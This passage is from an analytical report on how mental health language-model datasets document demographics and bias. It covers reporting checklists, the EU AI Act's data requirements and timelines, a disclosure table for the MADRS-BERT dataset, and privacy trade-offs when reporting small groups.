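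| TRIPOD+AI | Eligibility, characteristics, and differences between demographic groups | Whether assessment was consistent across groups; assessors' qualifications and demographics if they used judgement | Performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Sources and characteristics of the training and test data | Guidelines, number and background of annotators, and their agreement | Discussion of fairness when interpreting results |
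| STANDING Together | Groups present and missing, and how people were assigned to them | Possible sources of bias in the labels | Performance in the groups that matter for the tool's use |

No single reporting standard covers everything researchers should report about a mental health dataset. Data statements work best for documenting differences in how people talk, because they include dialect and the annotators' first language. TRIPOD+AI is the most useful for documenting errors, because its checklist includes confidence intervals and results by group. A research team could combine the two in a couple of pages.

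Reporting standards are rules about disclosure, so a team can follow a checklist by stating that two students from the same background labelled all the data and that nobody tested for differences between groups. Readers would then know about these weaknesses, but the model would be no better.

#### Whether researchers follow them

The few available checks on reporting come from other branches of medicine. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney care. Information about the datasets was often incomplete, and few studies addressed fairness or bias. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. One cited a reporting guideline for language models, and none published its prompts in full.

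Some of these studies may be older than the guideline, so they are weak evidence that researchers ignore it. To find out whether a checklist improves disclosure, someone would have to compare similar articles from journals that require it and journals that don't. No such comparison seems to exist for mental health models.

### What European law requires

Reporting guidelines are binding only when a journal or funder requires them. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act legally requires developers of "high-risk" systems to address some of the same issues, including where the data came from, how they were labelled, and what they are assumed to measure. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, take suitable measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

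The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must reflect the setting where the developer intends the system to be used and have suitable statistical properties for the groups it is intended to be used on. A depression tool's assumption that a questionnaire measures the same thing in every group would clearly fall under these duties.

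The article gives no number for "sufficiently". Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps, and a developer who follows an official one is presumed to comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published only one standard, on quality management. Until they publish one on data, each developer has to argue that its dataset is representative enough.

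#### Which tools, and from when

A system counts as high-risk if it is a product that needs approval from an outside body, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Software that helps clinicians diagnose or rate depression will usually need this approval. The Act also lists high-risk uses directly, including the triage of emergency patients.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, which include medical devices according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

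By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can limit the Act's requirements for medical devices in those areas, including the requirements on data.

Most of the models in published studies are also outside the EU AI Act because they are used only for research. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that turned MADRS-BERT into a product for European clinics would lose that exemption and have to justify relying on 44 patients from one hospital.

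The law requires developers to give their technical documentation to regulators and approval bodies, but the public will not necessarily see a demographic table. Clinics receive instructions for use, which must include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

### A disclosure table for MADRS-BERT

A clinic could find answers to most of its questions in a short table. The one below applies items from the reporting instruments to the dataset from Weber and colleagues. "Supplement" includes the supplementary file to the earlier version of their article.

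| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested uses | Decision support, monitoring, low-resource settings | Reported |
| Target population and its make-up | – | Unknown |
| Site and eligibility | Psychiatric University Hospital Zurich; aged 18–65, German or Swiss German, current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, with several exclusions | Reported |
| People who declined | – | Unknown |
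| Patients and interviews | 44 patients, 65 interviews; 61 further synthetic interviews | Reported |
| Age | 26 under 35, 8 aged 35–49, 10 aged 50–65 | Supplement |
| Gender | 27 women, 15 men, 2 non-binary people | Supplement |
| Diagnoses | 32 with a depressive episode or recurrent depression | Supplement |
| Ethnicity, migration and education | – | Unknown |
| First language and use of dialect | – | Unknown |
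| Raters' training | A psychotherapist, a senior psychologist and trained psychology master's students | Reported |
| Number of raters, their age, gender and background | – | Unknown |
| Whether raters knew the diagnosis | – | Unknown |
| Agreement between raters | – | Unknown |
| Errors on real interviews alone | Tested separately | Supplement |
| Errors by age or gender | – | Unknown |
| Access | Transcripts private; code, weights and synthetic interviews public | Reported |

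Eight of the 17 entries are unknown, but this study reports more about its participants than four fifths of the articles that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed do.

Some of the unknown entries are easier to fill than others. Weber and colleagues already have the data to report errors by age and gender, but they cannot fully reconstruct agreement between their raters because the team did not consistently save the individual scores from before each discussion. They cite research in which MADRS raters agreed closely (intraclass correlations of 0.87 to 0.98), but those were different raters. Drafting the table before recruitment would have made it obvious that the team needed to save both scores.

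Filling in a table can also reveal inconsistencies. The article reports 1,242 passages for training and testing, but 126 interviews with nine symptoms each would give 1,134. The article does not explain the difference of 108, which would match another 12 interviews.

### Small groups and privacy

More detail helps readers judge a dataset, but it can also expose the people in it. The MADRS-BERT study included only psychiatric inpatients who had had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so knowing that someone took part reveals both facts about them. The supplement also lists each patient's age, gender, diagnoses and medication. Someone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had taken part could narrow the list to two people.

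Disclosure risk depends on more than the number of people in a cell (one entry in a table of counts), so researchers should look for groups in which everyone has the same diagnosis as well as for very small groups. "Three Hispanic participants had depression" reveals little about any one person if 25 other Hispanic participants did not have it. If those three were the only Hispanic participants, the same sentence would reveal the diagnosis of all three.

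#### Suppression

The simplest protection is to hide every count below a minimum, often 5 or 10. The earlier breakdown of these patients by age band and gender has seven non-empty cells, containing 16, 8, 7, 4, 4, 3 and 2 people. A minimum of 5 leaves three cells visible, and a minimum of 10 leaves one.

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden table cell from the totals. If a study reports 44 patients, of whom 27 are women and 15 are men, the hidden number of non-binary patients has to be 2. Researchers must then hide a second number or round the total.

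Suppressing small numbers also makes studies harder to combine, and it obscures the groups that later researchers most need to count. If ten hospitals each report "fewer than 5" patients from a group, and each has at least one, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 40.

#### Coarser categories

Merging categories keeps everyone in the table. If the two older age bands become "35–65", the cells for women and men contain 16, 11, 8 and 7 people, and none falls below 5. But readers can no longer see that the dataset has only three men aged 50 or over, which a clinic for older patients would want to know.

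Some small groups can't sensibly be merged with another. Counting the two non-binary patients as women or men would be wrong, and an "other" category would still contain only two people. Separate totals for age and gender are often a better compromise than a table that combines them in broad categories, because they reveal less about individuals and keep the narrow age bands.

#### Controlled access

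Under controlled access, approved researchers receive the exact data after agreeing to conditions, as with DAIC-WOZ. They can calculate errors for any group or correct a mistaken count. But a clinic choosing a tool, or a patient asking about it, will rarely qualify for access and has to rely on someone else having done the analysis.

For most small clinical datasets, it makes sense to publish separate totals for each attribute, name the smallest groups without giving their exact counts, and keep the row for each patient under controlled access. Researchers should also publish the minimum count below which they hide numbers, so that nobody mistakes a hidden number for zero.

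#### Permission to use sensitive data

European privacy law restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin, which can also affect whether researchers or companies may check for bias. Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, lets developers use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. It also covers organisations that use a high-risk system, so a hospital could test a purchased tool on its own patients, though the article does not require this.

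In January 2026, European data protection bodies recommended limiting this permission to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. According to Cooley, the Commission had proposed a broader rule, and lawmakers restored the strict one.

Two of the conditions could hinder bias checks. Developers cannot pass the sensitive data to other parties under this rule, which makes it difficult to pool patient records from several hospitals, though combining error counts that identify nobody should be easier. Developers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so they may be unable to run the same test on the next version of the model. Explicit consent from patients may be another legal route, if researchers ask for it at recruitment.

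### Who chooses the demographic categories

A disclosure table can only show differences between the groups a study recorded. Researchers usually choose these groups, often by copying the categories from a national census or an earlier study. Bleuze and colleagues describe themselves as French, White researchers in language technology and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant aspects of bias. Few articles give this much detail about who made such decisions.

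*The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* quotes a World Health Organization list of protected characteristics that includes age, sex, gender, income, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and ability. The list is a starting point, but it leaves out first language and dialect, which may matter more to a model that receives only a transcript.

Racial and ethnic categories are especially hard to transfer between countries. In Britain, "Asian" most often refers to people of South Asian origin, while in the United States it also covers large Chinese and Filipino communities. "Hispanic" is a standard category in American research but would describe very few patients in Zurich. France severely restricts collecting data on ethnic origin, and Swiss statistics rely mainly on nationality and migration background. Results for the same category in two studies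 can therefore describe different groups of people, and sometimes the results can't be compared at all.

Categories can also change within a country. American federal surveys long asked about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a person could be recorded as both Hispanic and White. Revised standards from 2024 combine the two questions. If researchers sort everyone into "White" or "Hispanic", where they put people who would choose both can change the error rates for both groups.

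A demographic table should name its categories and state how the researchers assigned people to them, because different methods can put the same person in different groups. Participants can describe themselves, a clinician can fill in a form for them, or software can guess from their writing, as in the Twitter study by Aguirre and colleagues.

People from the affected groups can help choose categories that make sense to them. In STANDING Together, a committee of patients and members of the public drew on their own experience of health inequality to guide the project's scope. A clinical study could similarly ask a few patients to comment on the demographic form before recruitment starts.

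A practical approach is to record a few attributes the same way everywhere, such as age, gender, education and first language, and to add others that matter locally. In Zurich, those might be country of birth and whether a patient speaks Swiss German at home. A free-text answer alongside the fixed options would let later researchers regroup people if the original categories prove wrong.
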